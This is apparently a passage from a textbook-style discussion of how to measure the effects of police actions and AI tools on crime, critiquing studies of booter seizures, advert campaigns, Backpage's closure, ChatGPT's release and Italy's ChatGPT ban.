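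The conflict with the Cambridge result is smaller than it looks. Kopp and colleagues took their "before" figures from November and December, entirely within the autumn drop, so their baseline was unusually low. Collier and colleagues add that such a short window does not account for seasonal effects. The teams also counted different attacks. Kopp and colleagues' count of systems under attack covered only floods reflected off internet time servers, while the December fall in the Cambridge decoy data was mainly in attacks that used another type of server.

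### A British advertising campaign

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing, while those on American targets grew faster than before. Collier and colleagues put both countries on a scale that starts at 100 in June 2016 and compared the slopes of the two lines:

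| | Slope in 2017 | Slope during the campaign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| US | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the adverts' effect is the change in the UK slope minus the change in the US slope, or −3.3 − 1.5 = −4.8. Because the outcome is a slope, this estimate allows the two countries to grow at different rates, but it assumes that without the adverts, growth in the UK would have changed by the same amount as in the US. If it would have changed by the same percentage instead, the UK slope would have been 3.2 × 6.8/5.3 = 4.1, and the effect is −4.2. The choice between amounts and percentages can reverse the estimated effect of a gun law, but it makes little difference to this estimate.

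Data from other countries also support the comparison. Attacks on France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland kept rising until the Webstresser seizure in April 2018. That seizure then reduced attacks on the US more than attacks on the UK, so the comparison with the US should understate the adverts' effect. But only one of the seven countries had the adverts, so the p-value in a placebo ranking could not be lower than 1/7, or 14 per cent, however flat attacks on the UK stayed.

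A more serious problem is that the NCA was also visiting suspected booter users at home and inviting them to workshops at the same time, as Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) point out in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*. A comparison with America can't separate the effect of the adverts from that of the visits, because both happened only in Britain. The advert campaign was also small, with about 12,700 appearances and 517 clicks in January 2018. Attacks stayed flat until August, two months after the adverts stopped, which could mean that the warnings had a lasting effect or that something else was holding attacks down.

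The adverts reached attackers in Britain, but the decoys counted attacks on British victims, wherever the attackers were. If many British customers attack foreigners, the campaign will also reduce attacks in the comparison countries, and the estimate will be too small. There is little evidence on how large this spillover is. In one leaked booter database, 731 of 1,521 attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. At that rate, adverts that stopped a fifth of all attacks by people in a country would reduce attacks on that country by only about a tenth, which would be easy to miss in such noisy data.

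### Seven more campaigns

Moneva and Leukfeldt tested seven later campaigns, which police ran in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. They used the Cambridge decoys and compared each country with three or four others without adverts. Attacks rose by 29.6 per cent during one Dutch campaign and fell by 36.1 per cent during the Portuguese one. The other five estimates ranged from −26.9 to +14.1 per cent, and none was statistically significant.

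If the adverts had no effect, seven independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one significant result about 30 per cent of the time. With four or five countries in each regression, the true rate could well be higher. The Portuguese fall also depends on the starting point. Attacks were 36 per cent lower when measured against the whole earlier period, but in the seventh week they were 142 per cent higher than in the week before the campaign, which happened to be quiet.

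The comparison countries are also open to question. The researchers dropped countries whose earlier trends differed from Britain's until no significant difference remained. This can make trends look parallel when they are not, a danger Jonathan Roth described in tests for earlier trends. The flat British trend is still the best evidence that such adverts work, but it comes from one country, and the later campaigns did not clearly reproduce it.

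### Seizures in December 2022 and May 2023

The largest operation against booters began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in December. The NCA also set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them about the law.

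For *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues worked with the police and hosted the warning page shown on seized domains. This gave them unusually good data on the operation, because they could count visitors to those domains directly. For other sites, they relied on estimates from a web analytics company.

Of the 48 booters that lost domains in December, 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that lost domains in May came back, in a median of 42 hours. The new sites usually looked like the old ones, with a slightly different address, but they had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors.

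Attacks fell much less than visits. Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the first wave and recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had almost no visible effect. The two largest booters, which by their own figures carried out over half of all attacks, survived both waves. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, attributes the recovery to "a scattering of smaller services". Visits were also a poor guide to attacks because some customers never open the website and instead send orders automatically from their own software. Some of that software kept sending orders to seized domains for months.

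A researcher who had counted only visitors would have concluded that the operation nearly destroyed the market.

### Four records of the same attacks

No single source covers all denial-of-service attacks, so the team used four, each with two years of data. The Cambridge decoys, called Hopscotch, and a second decoy network, AmpPot, log only reflected attacks in which a booter happens to use one of the decoys. Netscout, a security company, also records attacks sent directly to the victim. But its customers' systems pass on only alerts of medium severity or higher, so it may miss the short, weak attacks that booters typically sell. The booters' own totals cover every type of attack, but the owners can exaggerate, and a closed site stops reporting even if its customers have moved to other sites.

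The table converts the regression results into percentages. UDP is the internet protocol that reflection relies on, and TCP is one that booters use less. Asterisks mark statistically significant results. The middle column covers the same weeks a year earlier, when there were no seizures.

| Record | After December 2022 | Christmas 2021 | After May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | −39%* | −37%* | +27% |
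| AmpPot | −43%* | +24% | −33% |
| Netscout, UDP | −16%* | −18%* | +3% |
| Netscout, TCP | −1% | −20%* | +3% |
| Booters' own totals | −13%* | −9% | 0% |

All four sources show a significant fall in December 2022, at least in the kinds of attack booters mostly sell. Each source misses different attacks, so a fault in one is unlikely to explain the result. Netscout's separate figures for TCP also help identify the cause, because an equal fall in attacks of every kind would more likely have had a cause other than the seizures.

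Agreement between records protects only against measurement errors. Christmas affects the attacks themselves, so its effect appears in several records at once. The middle column works as a placebo test because there were no seizures in 2021, and the model does badly on it. Hopscotch shows almost as large a fall that year, and Netscout's UDP figures show a slightly larger one. If the effect is the difference between the two Christmases, only AmpPot shows a substantial one, at about −54 per cent. The effect is about −4 per cent in both Hopscotch and the booters' totals, and +2 per cent in Netscout's UDP figures.

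The model is supposed to remove seasonal patterns, but two years of data contain only two Christmases, and each has its own term in the regression. That leaves very little information about a normal Christmas. Vu and colleagues accept that their figures are an upper bound. They still think the seizures probably contributed, because 2022 was the only year when every source showed a significant fall, and because the UDP attacks recorded by Netscout reached their lowest level then. Their inference is reasonable, though the size of the contribution is very uncertain.

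The records also disagree about May 2023, and the rows showing "no significant effect" differ in how large an effect they rule out. The 95 per cent interval for AmpPot runs from a fall of 58 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent, so a large fall is quite possible. The interval for the booters' own totals runs only from a fall of 9 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent. The claim that the second wave did little therefore depends mostly on those totals and on Netscout's data.

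### Posts that count twice

Sites that stayed open are a poor comparison for a closed site because the closed site's customers move to them, as may happen when a site for sexual deepfakes closes. This is a problem even though the sites sell the same thing to the same kind of people and their earlier trends may match perfectly.

Suppose the police act against site X, and its illegal posts fall from 200 to 100 a week. Posts on site Y rise from 200 to 260. Difference-in-differences with Y as the comparison gives

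(100 − 200) − (260 − 200) = −160

The two sites' combined posts fell by 40, from 400 to 360. The estimate overstates that fall by a factor of four and is larger than the fall at X alone.

The estimate counts every displaced post twice, first as a loss at X and then as growth that X supposedly avoided. Let r be the number of posts that disappeared and d the number that moved. Posts on X fall by r + d and posts on Y rise by d, so the estimate is −(r + 2d). Here r is 40 and d is 60, which gives −160. If all 100 posts had moved to Y, the estimate would have been −200, even though the action would have achieved nothing.

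When a takedown displaces harm into the comparison group, it looks more effective than it is. This bias runs in the opposite direction from spillover of the Connecticut kind, which makes a policy look less effective.

Adding X and Y together fixes the double counting, provided that no posts moved to a third site. But the total might have changed even without the police action. To estimate that change, a researcher needs a market that X's users are unlikely to enter, such as one in another language. If posts there grew by 5 per cent, the expected total for X and Y without the police action is 420, and the effect is 360 − 420 = −60.

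### Backpage and Craigslist

In March 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, a package of laws that removed legal immunity from websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. The classified adverts site Craigslist closed its personals section two days later, before the law took effect. This is an example of anticipation, in which people change their behaviour before an event because they expect it. On 6 April the Department of Justice seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex adverts, after a money-laundering indictment. FOSTA became law on 11 April, so a study that dated the policy from then would have put both closures in the "before" period.

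Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, studied the closures and not the law as such. Every American city lost both sites within two weeks, so there was no unexposed city to serve as a comparison. They used differences in exposure instead. Among 153 cities, the number of monthly adverts on the two sites had ranged from about 430 to 37,000 per 100,000 residents. If the closures mattered, outcomes should have changed more where people had used the sites more:

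outcome = city effect + month effect + β·(earlier adverts × after) + error

Parallel trends here means that without the closures, outcomes in heavy-use and light-use cities would have changed in the same way. Before the closures, outcomes in the two groups showed no sign of diverging.

The researchers first applied this to adverts on other sites. By the seventh month, β was 0.73, meaning that for every 100 adverts the closures removed, 73 extra ones had appeared elsewhere, a net reduction of about 27. Using the surviving sites as a comparison group would have put the reduction at 173. About three quarters of the increase was on sites outside the United States, beyond the reach of American law.

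Zeng and colleagues found no significant effect on reported sex trafficking, prostitution arrests, rape or murders of women, and concluded that the market had simply moved. The finding of no effect is fairly convincing for rape, since the standard error allows a change of roughly −3 to +8 per cent. For murders of women, the range is much wider, at about −23 to +20 per cent. Earlier research that they cite found that Craigslist's arrival had reduced such murders by 10 to 17 per cent, probably because women could screen clients and work indoors. The closures could have reversed nearly all of that reduction without the study detecting it.

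The trafficking figures are also weak because they depend on how hard the police look. In October 2017, a national FBI operation pushed reported cases more than six standard deviations above their average, and the researchers had to leave that month out. Even with better data, the design could not detect whether the closures frightened traffickers equally across the whole country. Its month effects absorb any change that was the same in every city, so β would still be zero.

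## ChatGPT's release as a test of cybercrime, 2022–2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free of charge and in most of the world at once. As with the closure of Backpage, there was no unaffected place to use as a comparison, so the obvious way to look for an effect on crime is to compare the months before the release with the months after. The email security company SlashNext did so and reported that phishing emails had risen by 1,265 per cent since the launch. This figure is weak evidence on its own because it doesn't account for any earlier trend, and because a company that sells email filters will also detect more phishing when it gains customers or improves its filter.

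In 2025 two information-systems researchers made a more serious attempt, using an interrupted time series with ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as the interruption. They argued that generative AI gives offenders new options, such as fluent text and simple scripts, and magnifies existing criminal intent. They therefore expected reported cybercrime to rise after the release.

### Two sets of reports

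Their first data set came from AbuseIPDB, a website where server operators report the internet (IP) addresses that attack them. It contains 464,190,074 reports from January 2022 to October 2023. The second came from Chainabuse, a site where people report cryptocurrency scams, and contains 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023. The researchers counted the reports in each week and fitted the segmented regression from the earlier theft example.

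| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly reports at the start (b0) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly trend before the release (b1) | +14,110 (p = 0.057) | +4.2 (p = 0.005) |
| Jump at the release (b2) | +1,120,000 (p < 0.001) | +722 (p < 0.001) |
| Change in the weekly trend (b3) | −16,670 (p = 0.079) | +10.2 (p = 0.044) |
| Variation explained | 58.5% | 67.2% |

The jump of 1.12 million reports a week to AbuseIPDB was about a quarter of the level expected from the earlier trend, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 14 to 35 per cent. ChatGPT was released about 48 weeks into the series, when that trend implied 3,931,000 + 48 × 14,110, or about 4.6 million, reports a week.

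The researchers called the weekly decline of 16,670 trivial next to the jump. But the jump happens once, while the decline adds up. After k weeks, the estimated effect is

1,120,000 − 16,670·k

which reaches zero after about 67 weeks, in March 2024. The data end well before that, and by the last week the effect has already shrunk to about 6 per cent of the expected level. The change in trend is not statistically significant either. At one end of its confidence interval, the jump would disappear in 32 weeks, and at the other end it would never disappear. These data can't show whether the rise was temporary.

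The Chainabuse estimates are proportionally larger. The earlier trend implied about 950 reports a week at the release, so the jump is 76 per cent. By the end of the series, the estimated effect slightly more than doubles the number of reports.

The stated Chainabuse total also doesn't match the regression. In a least-squares regression with a constant, the fitted values must sum to the same total as the data. The AbuseIPDB coefficients imply about 470 million reports, close to the stated total, but the Chainabuse coefficients imply only about 164,000 over 145 weeks, against a stated 281,115. Either the weekly series leaves out some 117,000 reports, or the total and the regression come from different versions of the data.

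### Carry-over and the price of Bitcoin

The researchers ran two checks, the first for autocorrelation. About 0.60 of one week's error in the AbuseIPDB series carried over into the next, so by the rule of thumb given earlier, 95 such weeks are worth only about 24 independent ones. When the researchers allowed for the carry-over, the standard error of the jump rose from 249,000 to 307,000, but the jump was still highly significant. Chance fluctuation is therefore an unlikely explanation for it. However, all four coefficients are identical with and without this allowance, to every printed digit. Allowing for carry-over normally shifts them a little, so the software may have stopped at its starting values, in which case the new standard errors are not reliable.

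The second check accounted for Bitcoin's price, since rising prices might attract both investors and criminals. When the Chainabuse regression included both the price and the carry-over, the jump was 700 reports a week, close to the original 722. It remained significant, but its confidence interval now ran from 58 to 1,342. The researchers reported that their findings survived this check, although the change in trend, which was the evidence for continued growth in crypto scams, was no longer significant (p = 0.26).

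The price therefore probably did not cause the jump. Neither check accounts for other events that winter or for changes in how many people used the two sites. The researchers acknowledged that observational data may miss confounders and advised caution about inferring causation.

### An effect in the first week

The regression assumes that the full jump occurs on the release date. But offenders have to hear about a tool, learn it and fit it into a business that already works, and Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) treat AI in cybercrime as an innovation that offenders adopt over time. If adoption is gradual, most of the effect should appear in the change of trend (b3) and little of it in the jump (b2). In the AbuseIPDB estimates, the effect is instead largest in the first week and then declines.

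Data on malicious email suggest that attackers adopted AI gradually. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes research by the email security company Barracuda with Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The researchers found that the AI-written share of spam rose steadily after ChatGPT's release and reached 51 per cent in April 2025, more than two years later. Given this slow rise, it seems unlikely that the same technology increased attacks on servers by a quarter within days.

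The two researchers suggested that the later decline might reflect greater public awareness of AI scams and better security systems. Awareness may well reduce the number of people who fall for scams, but AbuseIPDB mostly records attempts that a server has detected, and awareness doesn't stop automated password guessing. Better detection would, if anything, produce more reports.

Offenders could already use a language model before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, an earlier model, without a waiting list since November 2021. ChatGPT was free and very easy to use, so even a flawless study of its release would measure the effect of that extra convenience, not of generative AI as a whole.

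### Reports depend on who is reporting

For either site, the weekly count is a product:

reports = incidents × average number of reports per incident

The 76 per cent jump in Chainabuse reports could have occurred without any increase in scams. If the site became better known, so that people reported 8.8 per cent of scams there instead of 5 per cent, reports would rise by that amount.

Chainabuse had been growing from nothing since it opened on 18 May 2022, as announced in TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022). The study's series starts in January 2021, so the site did not exist for about 72 of the 100 weeks before ChatGPT. Reports dated to those weeks must have come from an older service or from users who entered past incidents. The counterfactual line is therefore based mostly on weeks when nobody could report a new scam to Chainabuse,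 and it can't predict how fast a six-month-old website would grow.

Chainabuse then absorbed an older competitor, BitcoinAbuse. Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues (2024) collected BitcoinAbuse reports for *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* and noted that the site began redirecting its users to Chainabuse in early June 2023. That was about 27 weeks after ChatGPT's release, well inside the "after" period, so an influx of reports then would tilt the second line upwards. On 11 October 2023, the day after the study's Chainabuse data end, TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had acquired BitcoinAbuse and combined all the earlier reports on one platform. If the researchers downloaded their data after the merger, some of those reports may be in their total. BitcoinAbuse had received roughly 135,000 reports from January 2021 onwards, enough to account for the 117,000 that the coefficients leave out, though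 this explanation is a guess.

For a rough comparison, BitcoinAbuse received about 1,290 reports a week in 2022 and about 630 a week in the first five months of 2023, based on yearly totals from Gomez and colleagues. Reports halved there while they rose steeply on Chainabuse. People may have been moving to Chainabuse before the redirect. BitcoinAbuse may also have received less spam, since more than half of the 43,693 reports that Gomez and colleagues labelled did not describe any abuse, and many of those were advertisements. Both explanations are unrelated to ChatGPT and would change the count without any change in crime.

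AbuseIPDB is older and has had the same owner since March 2016, so the jump was not a new site's growth, but software files many of its reports. AbuseIPDB's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a limit of 1,000 automated reports a day for a free account. At that rate one account can file 7,000 a week, and 160 new accounts reporting to their limit would produce the entire jump of 1.12 million. The limits may have been different in 2022, but a few hundred new servers filing reports could raise the count as much as a worldwide increase in crime.

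The wording of reports also affects the count. An account can report the same address every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. If the comment is identical each time, the site only updates the first report, so the 96 become one. Some reporting scripts add technical details of each connection to the comment, and these can differ every time. A small change to a popular script could therefore multiply the count even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

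Finally, AbuseIPDB publishes data only for the latest 30 days, so the researchers reconstructed earlier data from copies saved by the Internet Archive. Where consecutive copies are more than 30 days apart, data for some of the days between them may be missing. These gaps make a week appear to have fewer attacks, so if there were more gaps before the release than after it, they would create a false increase. The weekly figures also fluctuated much more after the release, which could reflect real changes in attacks or a change in the records.

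### November and December 2022

On 11 November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT's release, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, leaving many customers unable to withdraw their money. Some of them probably reported FTX as a scam, and others became targets for fraudsters who promise to recover lost funds for a fee. If the collapse caused a lasting rise in reports, the regression would attribute almost all of it to ChatGPT, because the collapse came so soon before the break between the two lines.

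Controlling for Bitcoin's price removes only the effect that FTX's collapse had on reports through that price. It doesn't remove reports from customers who couldn't withdraw their money, and they would have had the same reason to complain even if Bitcoin had recovered the next day.

The FBI's booter seizures of 14 December are a smaller problem. They should have reduced attacks, so they could hide a rise but not cause one. They also probably had little effect on AbuseIPDB's data, because the site does not accept reports of the UDP traffic that reflection attacks rely on.

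Christmas is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the AbuseIPDB series begins in January 2022 and its only December comes after ChatGPT's release. The regression therefore counts any usual December rise as part of the release's effect.

A comparison series could address several of these objections at once, but the study doesn't have one. Both of its data sets show a jump, which makes it somewhat less likely that either jump is a fluke, but this doesn't replace a comparison with a group that was not exposed to ChatGPT.

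### Crimes that need words

The same data could support a much better test, because ChatGPT should help with some crimes far more than with others. A phishing email or a romance scam depends on convincing text. A port scan, in which software checks which entrances to a machine are open, needs no text at all. Reports on AbuseIPDB carry labels for the type of attack, so researchers could compare the two kinds with difference-in-differences:

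ln(reports) = type effect + week effect + δ·(needs text × after) + error

The week effects absorb general growth in the use of the site, and δ measures how much faster the crimes that need text grew. An invented example shows the difference this can make:

| Type | Weekly reports before | Weekly reports after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Port scans | 4,000 | 5,000 | +25% |
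| Total | 4,200 | 5,300 | +26% |

An interrupted time series on total reports would put ChatGPT's effect at 1,100 extra reports a week. If port scans show how much reporting grew in general, phishing reports would have reached 250 a week without ChatGPT, so its effect on phishing is 50 extra reports a week.

AbuseIPDB says the attacks it collects come from automated software that scans millions of targets around the clock. Most of the 464 million reports may well be of this kind. If so, the series is closer to a placebo test than to a test of AI, and its jump of a quarter is a reason to suspect the records. Chatbots also help beginners write attack scripts, but anyone who wanted to scan the internet in 2022 could already download free software for it.

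Researchers running this test should publish their prediction before looking at the data. Six types of crime can be divided into an "affected" and an "unaffected" group in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways, and a researcher who tries enough of them will find one in which the affected group grew faster. The prediction should also state when the effect should appear and whether it should appear suddenly or gradually.

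Experiments can help researchers decide what to predict. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 7,700 participants received test emails. Emails that an AI model had tailored to each person, using information from web searches, attracted almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The advantage was about the same whether humans or AI had written the generic emails. This suggests that AI increases clicks mainly by making messages easier to personalise. ChatGPT could not search the web when it was released, so a sensible prediction for early 2023 would be a small effect that grew later.

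The test also has weaknesses. If a popular new script reports only port scans, those reports will grow faster for reasons unrelated to crime, and the comparison will hide a real rise in phishing. If AI makes phishing so profitable that offenders give up scanning, the comparison will count the switch twice, once as a rise in phishing and once as a fall in scanning, as it does with posts that move from one website to another.

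Crypto scams present a more practical difficulty, because victims often file reports under the wrong label. Among the BitcoinAbuse reports that Gomez and colleagues checked, 75 per cent of those filed under "ransomware" described no abuse, though 97 per cent of those filed under "sextortion", meaning threats to release sexual material, were correctly labelled. They built a classifier that uses a language model to label reports from the victims' own descriptions, and 92 per cent of its labels for new reports were correct. Even with accurate labels, the best comparison crimes are rare. One candidate is the deletion of a database for ransom, which made up 196 of the 43,693 labelled reports. At that rate, 950 reports a week would include about four, far too few to show a change of a few per cent.

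### Who wrote the spam?

Research on malicious email avoids some of these problems by looking for signs of AI use in the emails themselves. The team from Barracuda and the two universities examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Nobody can be certain whether a person or a machine wrote a given email, but the team could safely assume that people wrote nearly all of those sent before ChatGPT's release. The share of these older emails that a detector wrongly flags as AI-written is its false-positive rate.

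The logic is the same as in correcting a medical test. If a detector flags a share f of all emails, a share q of human-written ones and a share s of AI-written ones, then the true share of AI-written emails is

(f − q) ÷ (s − q)

Suppose a detector flags 3 per cent of the old emails, 81 per cent of emails that researchers generated with AI, and 42 per cent of this month's spam. The AI-written share of the spam is then (42 − 3)/(81 − 3), or half. This assumes that the detector still wrongly flags 3 per cent of human writing, which becomes less certain every year as people use writing aids and perhaps begin to write more like chatbots.

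Using its most precise detector, the team estimated that 51 per cent of spam was AI-generated in April 2025, a figure it considered conservative. The estimate for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money, was only 14 per cent. Many people would have predicted the reverse, since a forged request to a finance director depends more on good writing than an advert for pills does. A researcher who divided crimes by how much they need text, without checking who used AI, would have made the same mistake.

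The AI-written emails were more formal than the others and had fewer mistakes, but conveyed no more urgency. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), lead researcher Wei Hao concludes that attackers use AI mainly to improve their writing, not to change their strategy. They also seem to use it to produce many versions of a message and see which ones get past filters.

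None of this measures extra harm. If spammers sent 100 emails a day both before and after ChatGPT's release, and a chatbot now writes 51 of them, the AI-written share is 51 per cent but there are no extra emails. The extra harm could also be large, if the new emails fool more people or get past more filters. The study would miss part of that harm because it includes only emails that Barracuda detected.

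The AI-written share is more useful as a measure of exposure. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* recommends collecting more such indicators, including AI-generated code in malware and discussion of AI tools on criminal forums. Researchers could then test whether the types of crime in which AI use spread fastest also grew fastest. They could start by comparing spam with business email compromise, because Barracuda records both and new customers would tend to increase both counts. If AI had greatly increased the volume of malicious email, spam should have grown faster than business email compromise as its AI-written share rose towards 51 per cent, unless Barracuda's filters had improved more at catching one type than the other.

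## Bans, regional launches and changing exposure as comparisons, 2023–2026

Unlike ChatGPT's release, some events left an unexposed or less exposed group for comparison. A regulator's action made ChatGPT unavailable in one country for four weeks, and a petition website gave its AI writing tool to some countries before others. An image generator suited one kind of art much better than another. Researchers have used these events to study work and writing, and could in principle use the same designs to measure misuse.

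### Italy without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train it. This reason is convenient for researchers because the authority was not reacting to a bad month for programmers or a wave of fraud, whereas Governor Ribicoff was reacting to a rise in traffic deaths. The ban was also sudden, so people had little time to prepare for it.

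Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing software developers in Italy with developers in Austria and France. They used the public records of over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Their difference-in-differences analysis compared the last Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the first Monday and Tuesday after it. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent for two working days and then recovered.

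"Output" here means releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to download. On an average day, 2.4 per cent of the developers published one. The ban lowered this by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, or half, but the standard error was 0.5 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 9 per cent to a fall of about 91 per cent. The fall appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Their total activity and two broader measures of their output did not change significantly, and developers without an affiliation showed no significant change on any of the four measures. Only one of the eight results was therefore significant, and eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time if the ban had no effect.

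The recovery is uncertain too. For the next three working days, the estimate was a fall of 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.4, which is consistent with both no effect and a fall of 45 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the standard errors are calculated as if each developer were separate evidence, although the ban affected only one country.

A further paper on the ban by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' work in the four days after the ban, according to *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025). The claim that the ban halved output is therefore poor evidence of how much ChatGPT helped programmers at the time.

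The 2023 study's findings on how people got around the ban matter more for research on misuse. Kreitmeir and Raschky collected daily figures for 25 EU countries on Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and on the number of people using Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. They compared Italy with a synthetic Italy built from the other countries and found that use of these tools rose significantly after the ban. They suggested that developers produced less for two days because they were busy finding a way around the ban. If so, even a real fall in releases would measure the effect of the disruption rather than the value of ChatGPT.

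### A ban that starts and stops

Bonabi and colleagues studied the eight weeks before the same ban, the four weeks it lasted, and the four weeks after it ended. They compared developers in Italy with developers in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all.

Researchers can test the effect of a temporary ban twice, when it starts and when it ends. In an invented example, the average developer's weekly output starts at 100 both in the place with the ban and in the place without it.

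| | Before | During the ban | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 100 | 94 | 102 |
| Comparison countries | 100 | 101 | 103 |

Difference-in-differences gives (94 − 100) − (101 − 100) = −7 when the ban starts and (102 − 94) − (103 − 101) = +6 when it ends. To produce both numbers, a confounder would have to start and end in Italy at the same times as the ban. A lasting Italian tax change in April, for example, could explain the −7 but not the +6.

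Bonabi and colleagues found that losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4 per cent, measured by the code they contributed and the projects they started, and reduced their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, their reviews and discussions of other people's code increased by 9.6 per cent. Each figure comes from either the start or the end of the ban, so none of them alone can show that an effect appeared when access was lost and reversed when it returned. The effect on new languages might not reverse quickly anyway, since developers need more than a week to make up a month of missed learning.

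These estimates are averages over every developer, including those who never used ChatGPT and those who kept using it through a VPN. The effect on the people who really lost it is larger:

effect on all developers = share who lost access × effect on those who lost it

Suppose 30 per cent of Italian developers used ChatGPT and a third of them got around the ban. Then 20 per cent of developers lost access, and an average fall of 6.4 per cent across all developers would mean a fall of 32 per cent among those who lost access. Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs and rival chatbots made little difference to their results. That may be right for programmers, but people who commit fraud have more reason than most people to have a VPN already.

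### Australia's eleven weeks

Change.org, a petition website, added a tool in 2023 that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October, and Australians got it in mid-December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used Australia as the comparison for those eleven weeks.

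The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, which limits their ability to choose a favourable result afterwards. They also left out the 26 weeks before the full launch, when the company was testing the tool on an unknown share of users. Before those weeks, trends in the four countries had been similar. They estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions posted by people with access to it, so the dilution that weakens the Italian estimates is a smaller problem here.

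| Measure | Estimated change | 95% interval | Relative to the earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length, in words | +53.6 | 47.1 to 60.2 | +49% |
| School grade needed to read the text | +1.5 | 1.1 to 1.8 | +19% |
| Similarity between petitions | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 | +23% |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 points | – |

The petitions became longer, more elaborate and more alike, but they did not attract more support. In the last row, the largest gain consistent with the data is 1.3 percentage points, on a site where about 35 per cent of petitions receive a comment, so any benefit was small. The share of petitions that reached ten signatures did not improve either.

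Yet when Corpus and colleagues had independent raters judge the petitions, the raters found those written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive. An uplift trial that measured only these ratings would have led researchers to expect more successful petitions. Similarly, a chatbot could improve a fraudster's emails in every rater's opinion without bringing in more money, if victims respond mainly to something else.

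The study depends on Australia being a fair comparison during those weeks. Australians voted in a national referendum on 14 October 2023, and if the campaign made them more likely to comment on petitions, the tool would look less useful than it was. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India, but New Zealand held a general election on the same day as the referendum. This doubt applies only to the results on support, because a referendum in Australia is unlikely to explain why petitions elsewhere became 50% longer.

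ChatGPT was available in all four countries throughout, so the study measured the effect of building a convenient tool into a website when people could already get similar help elsewhere. A study of misuse with the same design would measure the marginal risk of one more product, not the harm from generative AI as a whole.

### Illustrators and comic artists

A third kind of comparison is between parts of one market that were unequally exposed, such as the cities that had used Backpage heavily or lightly before it closed. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies Pixiv, a large site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. On 3 October 2022 the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4 per cent of comics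 were, because the generator could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel.

Kim and colleagues studied artists who did not use AI. After the launch, illustrators posted 10.1 per cent less than they would have if their output had changed as comic artists' output did. This estimate is too small if AI also discouraged some comic artists, and too large if illustrators switched to drawing comics, because the comparison would count each switch twice.

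Kim and colleagues measured exposure, which is the most useful part of their work for a study of misuse. Artists on Pixiv label their own AI images when they upload them, and the site runs a detector to catch false labels. This is more reliable than guessing at exposure from how much text a crime needs.

### Victims in one country, offenders in another

The Italian ban may be a poor test of whether ChatGPT increases fraud, because it applied to people in Italy and many of the people who defraud Italians may live elsewhere. A fraudster in another country could have kept using ChatGPT without a VPN for the whole four weeks to write to Italian victims in fluent Italian. A researcher would also need weekly fraud reports from Italy and a few neighbours, with the same definitions before, during and after the ban.

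Three quantities decide what the comparison would show. Let h be the share of the harm to Italian victims that comes from offenders in Italy, and s the share of the harm to victims in the comparison country that also comes from offenders in Italy. Let d be the proportion by which the ban reduces the harm that offenders in Italy do. The ban then lowers harm by h·d in Italy and by s·d in the comparison country, and difference-in-differences gives

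estimated change = −(h − s)·d

The figures in the table below are invented. In every row, the ban reduces the harm done by offenders in Italy by 15 per cent.

| Type of crime | h | s | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offender and victim know each other | 1.00 | 0.00 | −15% |
| Half the offenders are local | 0.50 | 0.10 | −6% |
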